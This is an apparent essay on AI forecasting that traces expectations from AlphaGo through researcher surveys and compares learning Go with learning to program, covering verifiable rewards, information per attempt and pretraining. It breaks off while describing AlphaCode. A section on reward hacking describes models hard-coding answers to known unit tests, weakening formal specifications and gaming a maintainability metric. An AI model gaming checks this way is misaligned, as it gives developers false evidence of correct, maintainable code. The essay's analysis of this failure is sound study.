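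*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected records of how programs had improved at chess, Go and several other problems. Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a unit of handicap. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and the number needed to make the game even measures the gap in skill. Progress was uneven from year to year. In a series of matches against strong young players, the handicap that programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another point did not fall for three years. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Grace attributed roughly half of the progress in each game to faster hardware, though the chess estimates were very noisy.

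If programs improve by one stone a year, a ten-year wait implies a gap of about ten stones. The traditional maximum handicap is nine stones, which a strong player gives to a near-beginner. By January 2016, an experimental version of the program Zen had briefly held a rank of 7 dan, a grade for very strong amateurs, on the KGS server, and Facebook's program darkfmcts3 had reached a solid 5 dan. Neither was plausibly ten stones weaker than a professional. Both had also improved quickly by adding neural networks in the months before DeepMind published its result.

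Much of AlphaGo's lead over these programs came from its chips, and the Elo scale shows how much. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the scale predicts that the stronger player's share of wins will be

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which is 64% for a gap of 100 points and 99% for a gap of 800. Extra hardware was worth at least that much to AlphaGo, so its largest version should beat its smallest in about 99 games out of 100. The older programs in Grace's study gained something like 100 points each time their computing power doubled, and less once they were already strong. From AlphaGo's smallest version to its largest, the number of graphics chips doubled about eight times and the number of ordinary processors a little over five times. Grace's figure would therefore predict a gain of roughly 500 to 800 points. Anyone who had read her report and knew how many chips DeepMind would use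 could have foreseen most of the difference.

Team size matters too, since individuals, pairs and university groups had written most of the earlier Go programs. Brundage judged that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend for small teams with small computers. He could not say whether it was ahead of a trend adjusted for chips, data and effort, because hardly anyone was modelling such trends carefully.

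Brundage also made his own forecast just before the Seoul match. DeepMind had measured how AlphaGo's strength rose with hardware at two seconds per move. He extended that curve to the equivalent of five minutes per move and got a rating of about 3,500, close to Lee's level. He thought AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning, partly because Hassabis seemed so confident. AlphaGo won, but DeepMind had also retrained its networks since October, so the match was not a clean test of the curve.

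Ten months later, in January 2017, the blogger srconstantin compared trends across several branches of AI. Deep learning had brought clear jumps in image and speech recognition. In chess and Go, performance seemed to rise with hardware and data, with no obvious break when neural networks arrived. The most visible jump in chess came in 2008 with Rybka, an engine that used no neural network. Language tasks such as answering questions showed no special benefit from deep learning either, and srconstantin wondered whether it suited images and sound better than symbols. That was a fair reading of the data at the time, but the systems that now write software came out of language processing, one of the areas where the trend then looked least remarkable.

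### What researchers expected in 2016

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked machine learning researchers to predict when advances in AI would happen. They contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016, seven to fifteen weeks after the match with Lee. The survey included 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, each given to a random group of a few dozen respondents.

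Some respondents named the years by which they thought a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within fixed numbers of years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average crossed 50%. The two ways of asking gave different results when they should have given the same one, so the published dates average over both.

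The survey came too late to record what researchers had expected of ordinary Go. Grace and colleagues asked instead about a harder version, in which a program beats the best players after training on only as many games as those players have played. They told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself and that Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life. The median forecast was 2034 for this version of Go and 2024 for writing simple algorithms in the programming language Python. So just after AlphaGo's win, researchers correctly expected machines to write short programs before they could learn Go from as little practice as a person needs.

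The table sets this and some of the other forecasts beside what happened.

| Milestone in the 2016 survey | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | No well-known win |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019, in a different format |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | 2019, disputed |
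| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 to 2024, depending on the reading |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020, on a standard set of 57 |
| Beat the best Go players after a human amount of practice | 2034 | No known program |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025, on the previous year's problems |

Several of these outcomes depend on how one reads the question. The poker program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019, but the World Series is a tournament with a huge field, where even an excellent player usually loses. AlphaStar beat Serral 4–1, but five games against one champion are weak evidence that it would win "at least half the time". DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human reference score on all 57 games in the usual Atari test set, but there are hundreds of other Atari games. The Putnam result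 is a score of 118 out of 120 that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in late 2025, on an exam where the best human score was 90. Those problems were already public, so the model's training data could have included them or their solutions. Even with some allowance for that, the researchers' date looks about 25 years too late.

The wording matters most for the Python milestone. Grace and colleagues described a system that must write code for quicksort, a standard sorting method, given only a definition of a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted that way. In 2021 OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained on code, could write quicksort when asked in English. But its training data contained many copies of quicksort, so it may have recalled the method without being able to work it out from examples. If usable code is enough, the milestone was met in 2021, three years earlier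 than forecast, but a later date is defensible if the system has to infer the method from examples.

None of the milestones was professional software work. The closest item in the 2016 survey was the job of AI researcher, which involves a lot of programming. The median forecast for how long it would take machines to be able to do that job ranged from 80 years, among respondents who had been undergraduates in Europe, to about 124 years, among those from North America.

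### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), averaged over all the forecasts, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance always scores 0.25.

For 2017, Brundage gave a 90% chance that no human would defeat AlphaGo, which proved correct and brought a penalty of only 0.01. He also gave a 60% chance to a certain amount of progress at StarCraft through deep learning. He later marked this forecast false, for a penalty of 0.36, but added that a somewhat plausible reading would have made it true. That reading would have reduced the penalty by more than half, to 0.16.

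Levermore (2023) graded the 2016 survey's milestones in March 2023. He judged that the surveyed researchers had expected 9 of the 32 by then and that 10 had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21, only a little better than answering 50% every time. The score worsened to 0.26 when he made every predicted wait 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 when he shortened every wait by the same factor. So as of early 2023, the forecasts were not consistently too early or too late. Two days after publishing, Levermore changed his judgment of two milestones, one of them StarCraft, which raised the overall score from 0.19 to 0.21. He counted only public achievements, so a milestone that a laboratory had reached but not disclosed counted as not reached.

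In a count of milestones, errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. The same researchers had expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, two years before they expected AI to write simple Python code. No robot managed it by then. Someone who used their dates to plan a career would have worried about automation in shop work before programming, which was the wrong order.

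### How the dates moved

AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads, has repeated the survey three times with nearly the same questions. The main question is when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, gives the median dates from all four rounds. A second question is about the full automation of every occupation. The respondent numbers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and from the papers on each round.

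| Survey taken | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for AI to do every task moved by two years between the first and second surveys, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, MuZero and AlphaStar, and by twelve years between the second and third, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The obvious explanation is that researchers, as a group, took language models as much stronger evidence than games. The surveys can't prove this, since different people answered each time and the later surveys recruited from more conferences.

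A separate survey from 2019 fits the same explanation. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers then expected many milestones sooner than Grace and colleagues' respondents had in 2016. Their forecast for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller was 2034, compared with 2049 in the earlier survey. The paper suggests advances in language processing may be the reason.

The forecast date for AI to write simple Python code was 2024 in the 2016 survey, about 2027 in the 2022 survey, and 2025 in the 2023 survey. It moved later in 2022 even though, by that summer, Codex was a year old and programmers were paying for a coding assistant built on it. Respondents may have read the question strictly, or many may not have tried the tools. If the question is read more loosely, the 2016 respondents made a better forecast than later respondents, who could already buy such systems.

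*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the main paper on the 2023 round, also covers harder programming tasks. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment processing site from scratch, or download and fine-tune a large language model, without help. Coding agents can now assemble working applications in minutes, so AI has probably reached the payment site milestone early if a demonstration counts. If the site has to withstand fraud and meet a bank's legal requirements, it is much harder to tell whether AI has reached it.

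An agreed measurement avoids some of these arguments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. The median expert said 2030. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, said 2028, and the public said 2037. Once METR's figure passes eight hours, all three forecasts can be scored against the same result, though METR's tasks are narrower than a programming job.

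The medians themselves may also be unreliable. In the latest survey, the date for automating every occupation was 56 years later than the date for automating every task, although occupations are made up of tasks. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that turning the answers into a date requires judgement about how to fit each person's curve and how to combine the curves. Published accounts give the 2022 survey's median as either 2059 or 2060.

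The forecasts also depend on who answers the survey. The 2024 round went to 19,874 addresses and had a 10% response rate. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey drew its names. These researchers see new programming systems first, so having too few of them may make the forecast dates too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a bias in the other direction, since people who are optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to work in the field.

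### Two predictions made outside the surveys

In his Facebook post of January 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that the next sign of short timelines might be "a similar discontinuous jump in machine programming ability", short of human level but including things that people had considered impossibly difficult for AI. He gave no date or test for this forecast, so it is hard to judge whether it was right.

The best candidate is Codex, which in 2021 solved 28.8% of a set of short Python problems. GPT-3, released a year earlier, had solved none, but the step was less abrupt than those two scores suggest, because GPT-J, another language model of 2021, solved 11%. Such problems had probably not seemed impossible either, since the researchers of 2016 thought AI was only eight years from writing simple Python code. Yudkowsky did pick the right field, so his reading of the Go result as evidence about difficulty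 held up fairly well. Codex does not support his reading as a claim that the methods used for Go would be reused, because it learned by predicting code, with no self-play or tree search.

*Thoughts on short timelines* (late 2018) concluded from the same match that progress was slow. It argued against giving a 10% chance to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, within ten years, and put the chance at no more than 1–2%. The essay argued that if AGI were that close, ground-breaking results should be arriving all the time. Some people had counted AlphaGo as one, but it was more than two years old and nothing comparable seemed to have followed. A system that plays many games well after training on just one would have counted.

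A year without a striking AI result is usually only weak evidence against AGI being near. If each such year cuts the odds by a little over a fifth, two and a half of them would lower a 10% estimate to between 5% and 6%. The essay's estimate of 1–2% therefore depended on its other arguments, mainly that technologies that receive serious resources tend to improve gradually and that AI already had plenty of money and attention.

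The years were also probably not quiet. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and the first GPT model and Google's BERT, both built on it, appeared in 2018. They brought large gains on language tests and mattered more for programming than any game result of the period. Someone waiting for another AlphaGo could easily have missed them, because none of them beat a champion in front of a crowd.

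Some readers who replied to the essay made better forecasts. One predicted that machine learning would gradually pass every benchmark that people could define precisely, and that many of the most impressive results, including high-school mathematics and news text that readers cannot tell from a journalist's, would come within a decade. This has held up well. Another doubted that such benchmarks would show much about AGI, because the hardest part might be coordinating many abilities, as a company executive has to. The same reader said that an Atari program that learned in about as many tries as a person would be extremely impressive. In 2021 EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, exceeded the median human reference score across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. The second reader's distinction between benchmarks and a whole job also applies to contest programming and professional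 software work. Grace had similarly argued in her 2013 report that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones, so progress on well-defined measures tends to overstate the progress that people care about.

### Did people who moved their dates do better?

Answering this requires the date each person predicted before the match, the date they predicted afterwards, and the outcome. All three are available for very few people. The surveys of researchers began after Lee had lost. Yudkowsky became more worried but named no year. The 2018 essay gave a probability of AGI within ten years, but that period ends in late 2028. If AGI has not arrived by then, someone who said 2% will have done only slightly better than someone who said 10%, because both thought it unlikely.

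Judged on programming alone, people who took Go as a sign of faster progress have been more accurate than those who expected human-level AI to take centuries. But we can't tell from one outcome whether they reasoned well or were lucky. Some may have been right because Go did show that learning methods were more powerful than people thought. Others may have been enthusiasts who would have predicted earlier dates after any impressive result, including the ones that led nowhere.

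More milestones would help less than it seems. Suppose that one forecaster is right 60% of the time and another guesses at random, and that each makes ten yes-or-no forecasts. The better forecaster will get five or fewer right 37% of the time, and the guesser will get six or more right 38% of the time. It takes hundreds of forecasts to tell the two apart reliably. This also assumes that the milestones are independent, and those in the 2016 survey are not. Large language models made it feasible to automate writing school essays, answering factual questions, translating and writing simple Python. A forecaster would have been right or wrong about all four depending on a single judgement about that technology.

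A similar round of revisions is now under way. On 5 November 2026 METR published a report concluding that AI development at Anthropic, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes forecasters who became much more alarmed in the weeks around the report's publication, and a sceptic who complained that it "is missing too much", since Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. As with AlphaGo, people are drawing conclusions about all kinds of work from results on tasks with clear scores. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote that an intelligence explosion seems likely to happen in 2027. That date will make his forecast easier to grade than Yudkowsky's 2016 post, which gave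 no such year.

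## What Go and programming have in common as things to learn

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human teachers because a computer can set up, play and score millions of games of Go without human help. How much we can infer about programming from its success depends partly on how much of a programmer's work allows the same kind of practice. Andrej Karpathy gave three requirements for practice in a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) quoted: the learner must be able to start a fresh attempt, it must be able to make many attempts, and something must be able to reward them.

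Go meets these requirements about as well as any task could. The table breaks them down further and compares Go with contest programming and professional software work.

| Property | Go | Contest programming | Professional software work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known rules | Complete and short | Complete, in the puzzle and the programming language | Requirements partly unstated |
| Full view of the state | Yes | Yes, except for the hidden tests | No; much of it is in other systems and people's heads |
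| Possible actions at each step | At most 362 | About 100,000 tokens | The same tokens, plus commands and questions to colleagues |
| Length of an attempt | About 150 to 300 moves | Often thousands of tokens | 100,000 tokens or more, and sometimes months of work |
| Cost of an attempt | Very low | Low | High, especially if customers have to live with the result |
| Automatic score | Exact | Nearly exact | Covers only parts of the job |
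| Opponent of matched strength | Always available, as a copy of the player | None | None |
| Supply of human examples | Large, but AlphaGo Zero did not need it | Large | Very large for code, small for the reasons behind it |

The last column describes the whole job, but many of the tasks in it, such as fixing a bug that comes with a failing test, look more like contest programming.

### Why these properties matter in training

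A Go program can look ahead without playing the moves because the rules are known and the whole board is visible. In programming, running the code similarly allows a solution to be tried before it is used. A computer can run a contest solution, discard it and run the next one in an identical environment. This is harder in professional work, because if a failed experiment on a bank's server sends a real payment, resetting the server doesn't reverse it. The reason for an odd-looking line of code may also be known only to someone who has left the company.

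The number of possible actions matters because a learner can't try them all. A Go player chooses one of 361 crossings or passes. A language model chooses from around 100,000 tokens at every step, which is one reason developers have found it hard to use AlphaGo's kind of tree search in language models. But a trained model gives nearly all of these tokens a negligible probability, so it usually chooses among far fewer.

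The length and cost of an attempt determine how often the learner gets any feedback. In a May 2026 conversation with Eric Jang, Dwarkesh put this as a product:

learning per unit of computation = attempts per unit of computation × bits learned per attempt

The first factor falls as tasks get longer. An agent may have to do two days' worth of work before anyone can tell whether it built a feature correctly.

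Attempts at Go are now so cheap that Jang rebuilt a strong Go program with about $10,000 of donated computing, including about $3,000 for the final run. He had an advantage over DeepMind because he could practise against KataGo, an existing open-source program. He also found it useful to train first on a 9-by-9 board, where games end sooner, and then move the same network to the full board. Programming has no equally good small version, because short puzzles, though cheaper than large projects, leave out the unstated requirements that make large projects hard.

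A program learns more easily when its opponent is as strong as it is. Two copies of a player each win about half the time, whether they are beginners or champions, so the task gets harder as the player improves. Even when both copies play at random, one of them wins and the program can learn from the result. Jang thinks this is a major reason AlphaGo's training works so smoothly, because it never starts from a success rate of zero.

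Programming problems don't adjust themselves in this way, so developers have to choose them carefully. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, trained small language models to pick a correct solution from several candidates. They made sure that each set contained at least one correct candidate and that no more than half were correct. Otherwise, many sets would have contained only correct or only incorrect candidates, and the models would have learned nothing from them.

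### How much one attempt can teach

Information theory makes the difference between Go and programming more precise. An event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information, so rare events carry more than common ones. If a coding attempt passes its tests with probability *p*, learning whether it passed carries on average

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is at most 1 bit, when half of all attempts pass. Suppose instead that 1 attempt in 100 passes. A pass then carries 6.6 bits, but it happens only once in 100 tries. Each of the 99 failures carries about 0.0145 bits, because a failure was what everyone expected. The average is 0.01 × 6.6 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits per attempt.

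A learner that is shown the right answer gets −log₂ *p* bits each time, where *p* is the probability it had given that answer. Dwarkesh's example is an untrained language model completing "The sky is". By trial and error, it would need around 100,000 guesses to find "blue", and would learn almost nothing from each wrong one. If a training text contains the sentence, the model learns the answer at once.

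| Share of attempts that succeed | Average bits from pass or fail | Bits from being shown the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

These figures are simplified. Most programming problems have many correct solutions, and a model that is shown one of them also learns things that don't matter, such as the author's variable names. The figures also count all the information in an outcome, and a network may learn less than that.

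If an attempt runs to 100,000 tokens and ends in a single pass or fail, training gets at most 1 bit of feedback for all those tokens. Jang illustrated the problem with two equally good Go players who play 100 games of 300 moves each, of which one player wins 51. If the extra win came from a single clever move and everything else was chance, training that simply makes the winner's moves more probable has one useful example among about 30,000 moves. This can still work with millions of games, but it is very wasteful.

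The usual remedy is to subtract the expected result from the actual one, so that training reinforces only attempts that did better than expected. If a model normally solves a problem 40% of the time, a pass counts as +0.6 and a failure as −0.4. This removes some noise, but it doesn't identify which tokens in a successful attempt were responsible. If every attempt fails, the expected and actual results are both zero, so the model learns nothing.

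AlphaGo Zero avoided much of this difficulty because its search supplied a new target at every move. In the position imagined earlier, the network gave move B a probability of 10%, and search gave it 69% of the visits. Suppose that move A fell from 50% to 20%, and all the other moves together from 40% to 11%. The information in the new target, compared with the network's guess, is the sum of π · log₂(π / p) over the three options, where *p* is the network's probability and π is the share of visits, or about 1.5 bits. A single move can therefore supply more information than the maximum from a pass-or-fail result for a whole coding attempt.

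The program had to evaluate up to 1,600 positions to get this extra information, and many searches change the network's prediction much less than this. But a program that has the rules of the game can use computing power to get information this way without waiting for the game to end.

Search may be less essential to learning Go than this suggests. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) describe QZero, a program that trained without search or human games. They report that it reached about AlphaGo's level after five months on seven graphics cards. QZero learned to estimate the value of each move from the value of the position the move led to. In an early stage, when those estimates were still meaningless, it used the final result of the game instead.

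QZero makes it harder to credit search alone for the success at Go. But it still had an exact score, games that took little compute to play, and an opponent of equal strength, none of which professional software work offers. Its method also gave it a training target for every move, whereas a language model learns from one test result per attempt.

### How pretraining gets a model started

An AI that picked tokens at random would never start learning to code. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing one particular 20-token program is 1 in 10^100. Many different programs would pass a given test, but far too few to make up for those odds.

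Pretraining solves most of this problem because it shows the model the right answer at every token, as in the last column of the table above. By the time the model starts practising, it may solve a problem once in 100 attempts. Each attempt then provides roughly 450 times as much information as it would at a success rate of 1 in 100,000. Training on human games did the same for the 2016 AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero could skip this stage because it always had an opponent it could beat half the time, but a coding model has no such opponent, so it depends much more on human data.

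Karpathy wrote in his review of 2025 that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had become the major new stage in training language models that year (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Pretraining does not always raise the success rate enough. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that had to write programs in Dafny, a language in which a programmer states what the code must do and a checker tries to prove that it does. Before RL, the model's average reward on the validation problems was 0.022, so almost none of its attempts earned much reward.

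Partial credit is one way round this. A proof that a program is correct usually breaks down into many smaller facts, and the checker can reward each one. This replaces the single unlikely event in the calculation above with many likelier ones, each of which gives the model some information to learn from. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) used partial credit to train a model to repair the annotations that a proof relies on. At the start, 3.1% of the model's answers to new problems passed, and all of the early training signal came from partial credit. By the end of the run, 68.8% passed and the rate was still rising.

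### Does checkable work come first?

If training depends on the success signal, AI should improve soonest at work that a machine can check. The AI researcher Jason Wei made this argument in 2025 in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He began by noting that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly confirm a finished one. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

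According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He defines verifiability by five properties.

1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. The check closely tracks real quality.
5. The check can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

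He adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. Reading someone else's code for errors is tedious, but once somebody has written good tests, a computer can check any number of solutions quickly.

Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he says, a benchmark that lacked the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Nearly all the famous benchmarks are therefore easy to check, and results on them don't show how AI would have done on comparable tasks that are hard to check.

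Being able to check answers is also not enough for an AI to learn a task. Anyone can confirm the two prime factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them, but no AI has learned to find such factors, because a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was. Wei's law allows for this by covering only tasks that are "possible to solve". But the law depends heavily on that condition, and we often can't tell whether a task meets it until someone has solved it.

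Karpathy has used the same argument to explain why AI's abilities are so uneven. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach recounts Karpathy asking why models are extremely good at code and mathematics but can give foolish answers about whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash, when the car needs to be there too. Karpathy attributed this to the leading laboratories training their models through RL. The car wash question has an obvious right answer that a laboratory could easily reward, but even a checkable task needs someone to think of it and put it into the training.

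### A small function and a change that has to last

Two programming tasks show where the argument holds. One is to write a function that counts the working days between two dates. It has 40 unit tests, each of which checks the function's result for one pair of dates against a known answer. The other is to change a shop's billing system so that customers can pay in several currencies. Other programmers will have to understand and extend the billing code for years.

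The function has all five of Wei's properties. Everyone agrees on the right answers, a computer can run all 40 tests on thousands of versions at once in well under a second, and the versions can be ranked by how many tests they pass. A model can practise on functions like this in almost the same way as it could practise Go.

The billing change has hardly any of them. Experienced programmers may disagree about which design is better, and it could take three years to find out. By then the model that wrote the code will be long out of date. The shop can run only one version, so nobody will learn how the alternatives would have done. The result is also a poor guide to the quality of the original change, since it depends on how well the team handles the code afterwards.

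Wei uses the Instagram website as an example of something that takes a team of engineers years to write but that any layperson can quickly check. A layperson can open the site and see whether it works today, but can't see whether the code is secure, or whether adding a feature next year will take a day or a month.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, were much more optimistic about tasks like this. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They admitted that agents trained in simulators "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. But they argued that the human data behind language models is running out, and that a learner limited to it can't discover much that people don't already know.

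In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed that agents should learn from the results of their actions in the world. When an expert judges a piece of advice before anyone has tried it, the reward depends on the expert's opinion, and the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. A *grounded* reward comes from the consequences of following the advice. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. Silver and Sutton expected such signals to be plentiful, because the world is full of measurable quantities such as costs, error rates and sales figures.

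Somebody still has to decide which of these quantities matter. Silver and Sutton suggested training a separate network to do this. It would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and combine the measurements into one reward that fits the user's goal. If users were unhappy with the results, their feedback would adjust the network, so a small amount of human judgement could guide a lot of practice.

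The billing system does produce grounded signals. The shop can count errors and outages, and record how many hours each later change takes. So Silver and Sutton are right that professional work can be measured to some extent. But the calculation of bits applies to these signals too. They are few, arrive late, and depend on many things other than the code. Silver and Sutton acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that the time needed to act in the physical world and observe the results could slow progress. Although software runs quickly, whether it has aged well depends on customers and colleagues, who act more slowly.

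### Making slow results arrive sooner

Developers can shorten the wait by simulating future changes to the code. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives coding agents a series of tasks that each build on code the agent has already written. The tasks include adding features, upgrading to a new version and moving to different technology. Each step has its own tests, most of which also recheck behaviour from earlier steps. A shortcut in step 2 may therefore cause failures in step 5, hours later instead of years.

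Most steps give a reward of 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. For steps that ask the agent to make code faster, the reward is

r = c · v

where *c* is 1 if the outputs are still correct and *v* is 1 if the code has sped up by more than a reference solution did. Because the two are multiplied, fast but wrong code earns nothing, and neither does correct code that is too slow.

For the billing change, a developer could write five plausible later requests and see how easily the code can be changed to meet them. This would measure much of what programmers mean by "maintainable". It wouldn't cover requests that nobody thought of, and because the same agent would do all the work, it wouldn't show whether a human colleague could follow the code.

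AI can also do some of the checking. *VeriHarness* (2026) has a model compare several of its own attempts at a task and look for evidence in its working environment wherever they disagree. With two different models, using this evidence to revise the work raised average scores by more than six points over a single attempt. The paper suggests training models on the records of these checks as a next step.

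Results like these mean that uncheckable work can become checkable. But the difficulty of checking long tasks still limits progress. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that RL on long tasks tends to stall or collapse when rewards are sparse and hard to verify. It concludes that checking what agents do is often a bigger obstacle than their ability.

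### Programs that pass the tests and miss the point

A check can also reward the wrong thing. Suppose a model finds out what the 40 tests of the working-day function are. It could write a program that looks up the 40 answers in a list. This program would pass every test but be useless for any other pair of dates. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing what the people who set it wanted. If this program and a correct one both pass, they earn the same reward, so training makes both more probable. If the model finds the cheat more easily, training may reinforce it more.

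Tests can also leave out something the customer wanted, even when the model doesn't cheat. If none of the 40 tests includes a public holiday, a model may write a function that passes them all but counts Christmas Day as a working day.

Toshniwal and colleagues found signs that poor tests weaken training. They trained a selector to choose among a small model's solutions. On a 2025 mathematics exam, it raised accuracy from 38% to 54%, and perfect selection would have reached 60%. On programming problems, it raised accuracy from 33% to only 37%, and perfect selection would have reached 46%. The selector therefore achieved about three-quarters of the possible gain in mathematics but only a little over a quarter in programming. The researchers thought this was partly because unit tests pass some buggy programs and fail some correct ones, while checks on mathematical answers are more reliable,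 and partly because judging code requires a wider range of understanding.

A formal proof covers every possible input, but the checker only confirms that a program meets its stated specification. If a model can weaken the specification of a sorting program from "returns the same items in order" to "returns a list", it can prove almost any program correct. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* warns that a rising reward in its Dafny experiment could partly come from models changing the problem in ways that the checks against cheating don't detect.

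Partial credit increases this concern because it gives a model more ways to earn reward without fully solving a problem. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* therefore compared the reward during training with the share of new problems that the model fully solved. The two rose together, which is good evidence that the model was not just collecting partial credit.

Even Go has a mild form of this problem. Programs trained only to win often stop playing for points once the result looks settled, which human players find odd. Liu and Wang therefore gave QZero a bonus for larger margins. Under their formula, a win by half a point earns a reward of about 5.4 and a win by 49.5 points earns about 8.4. One extra term was enough to fix the problem because the margin in Go is an exact number, while there is no such number for how pleasant a billing system is to work on.

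A developer could try to invent a reward for maintainable code. Code is easier to maintain if each new feature requires changes in only a few files, so the reward could be higher when later changes touch fewer files. A model could then earn a high reward by putting the entire billing system into one file. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice such problems and correct the reward, much as managers adjust targets that their staff have learned to game, though they say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. Such correction works best when the damage shows up quickly, but a model may practise writing code that is hard to maintain for a long time before anybody complains.

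*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that no check of an AI's work will stay reliable permanently. Tests, written scoring guides and trained judges are all stand-ins for what people want. A check that works well on a weak model may fail on a stronger one, which can find gaps that the weak model could not. Developers then have to improve the check, and the cycle repeats. If this is right, professional programming will never have a fixed score as Go does, and any estimate of how quickly AI will improve should include the work of maintaining the checks.

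### Why the comparison gives no date

A comparison like this can help predict where a training method is likely to work. Contest programming is close to Go in most rows of the table. Its main disadvantage is the lack of an opponent, but pretraining and a careful choice of problems can largely make up for that. Someone who understood this in 2017 would have had good reason to expect RL to work on contest puzzles before it worked on whole software projects.

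The table could not have been used to predict when AI would master each game, because programs mastered games that look much alike as things to learn more than 20 years apart. Chess and Go have almost identical entries for rules, visibility, scoring and opponents, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 and AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016. Backgammon has dice, which should make it a little harder to learn by these criteria, yet self-play had produced a master-level program by 1994.

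The missing information is mostly how often a learner succeeds at first and how much computing it needs to improve from there. Both can change suddenly. In 2017, few people would have guessed that learning to predict text would let a model solve enough programming puzzles to begin improving, and they couldn't have worked this out from the properties of the puzzles.

Researchers can sometimes measure how much computing a task needs and extrapolate to larger tasks. In a 2021 paper, Andy Jones trained programs on small versions of a board game and could predict how much computing a larger board would require. Jang, who discussed the paper with Dwarkesh, hoped to use this kind of pattern to build a strong Go program more simply, but had not yet succeeded. He concluded that you usually need a working system before you can measure how it improves. In 2016 nobody had a system that could do even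 simple professional programming, so researchers had nothing to extrapolate from.

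## How methods from games entered programming systems

DeepMind's AlphaCode, AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve all write programs, but their designs differ much more than their names, which suggest a direct line from AlphaGo. AlphaDev is AlphaZero applied to a new kind of game, while AlphaCode is a language model that uses neither self-play nor tree search. Whether work on games brought expert programming sooner depends on such differences in design, and on what DeepSeek and OpenAI built.

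### AlphaCode's million attempts

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's system for contest programming. Two of the paper's lead authors, Julian Schrittwieser and Thomas Hubert, were also lead authors on the MuZero and AlphaZero papers, but most of AlphaCode's design came from language modelling.

1. Pretraining teaches a transformer to predict 715 GB of public code in 12 programming languages.
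2. Further training on 13,328 contest problems, with solutions that people had submitted, adapts the model to contests.
3. Given a new problem, the model writes up to a million programs.
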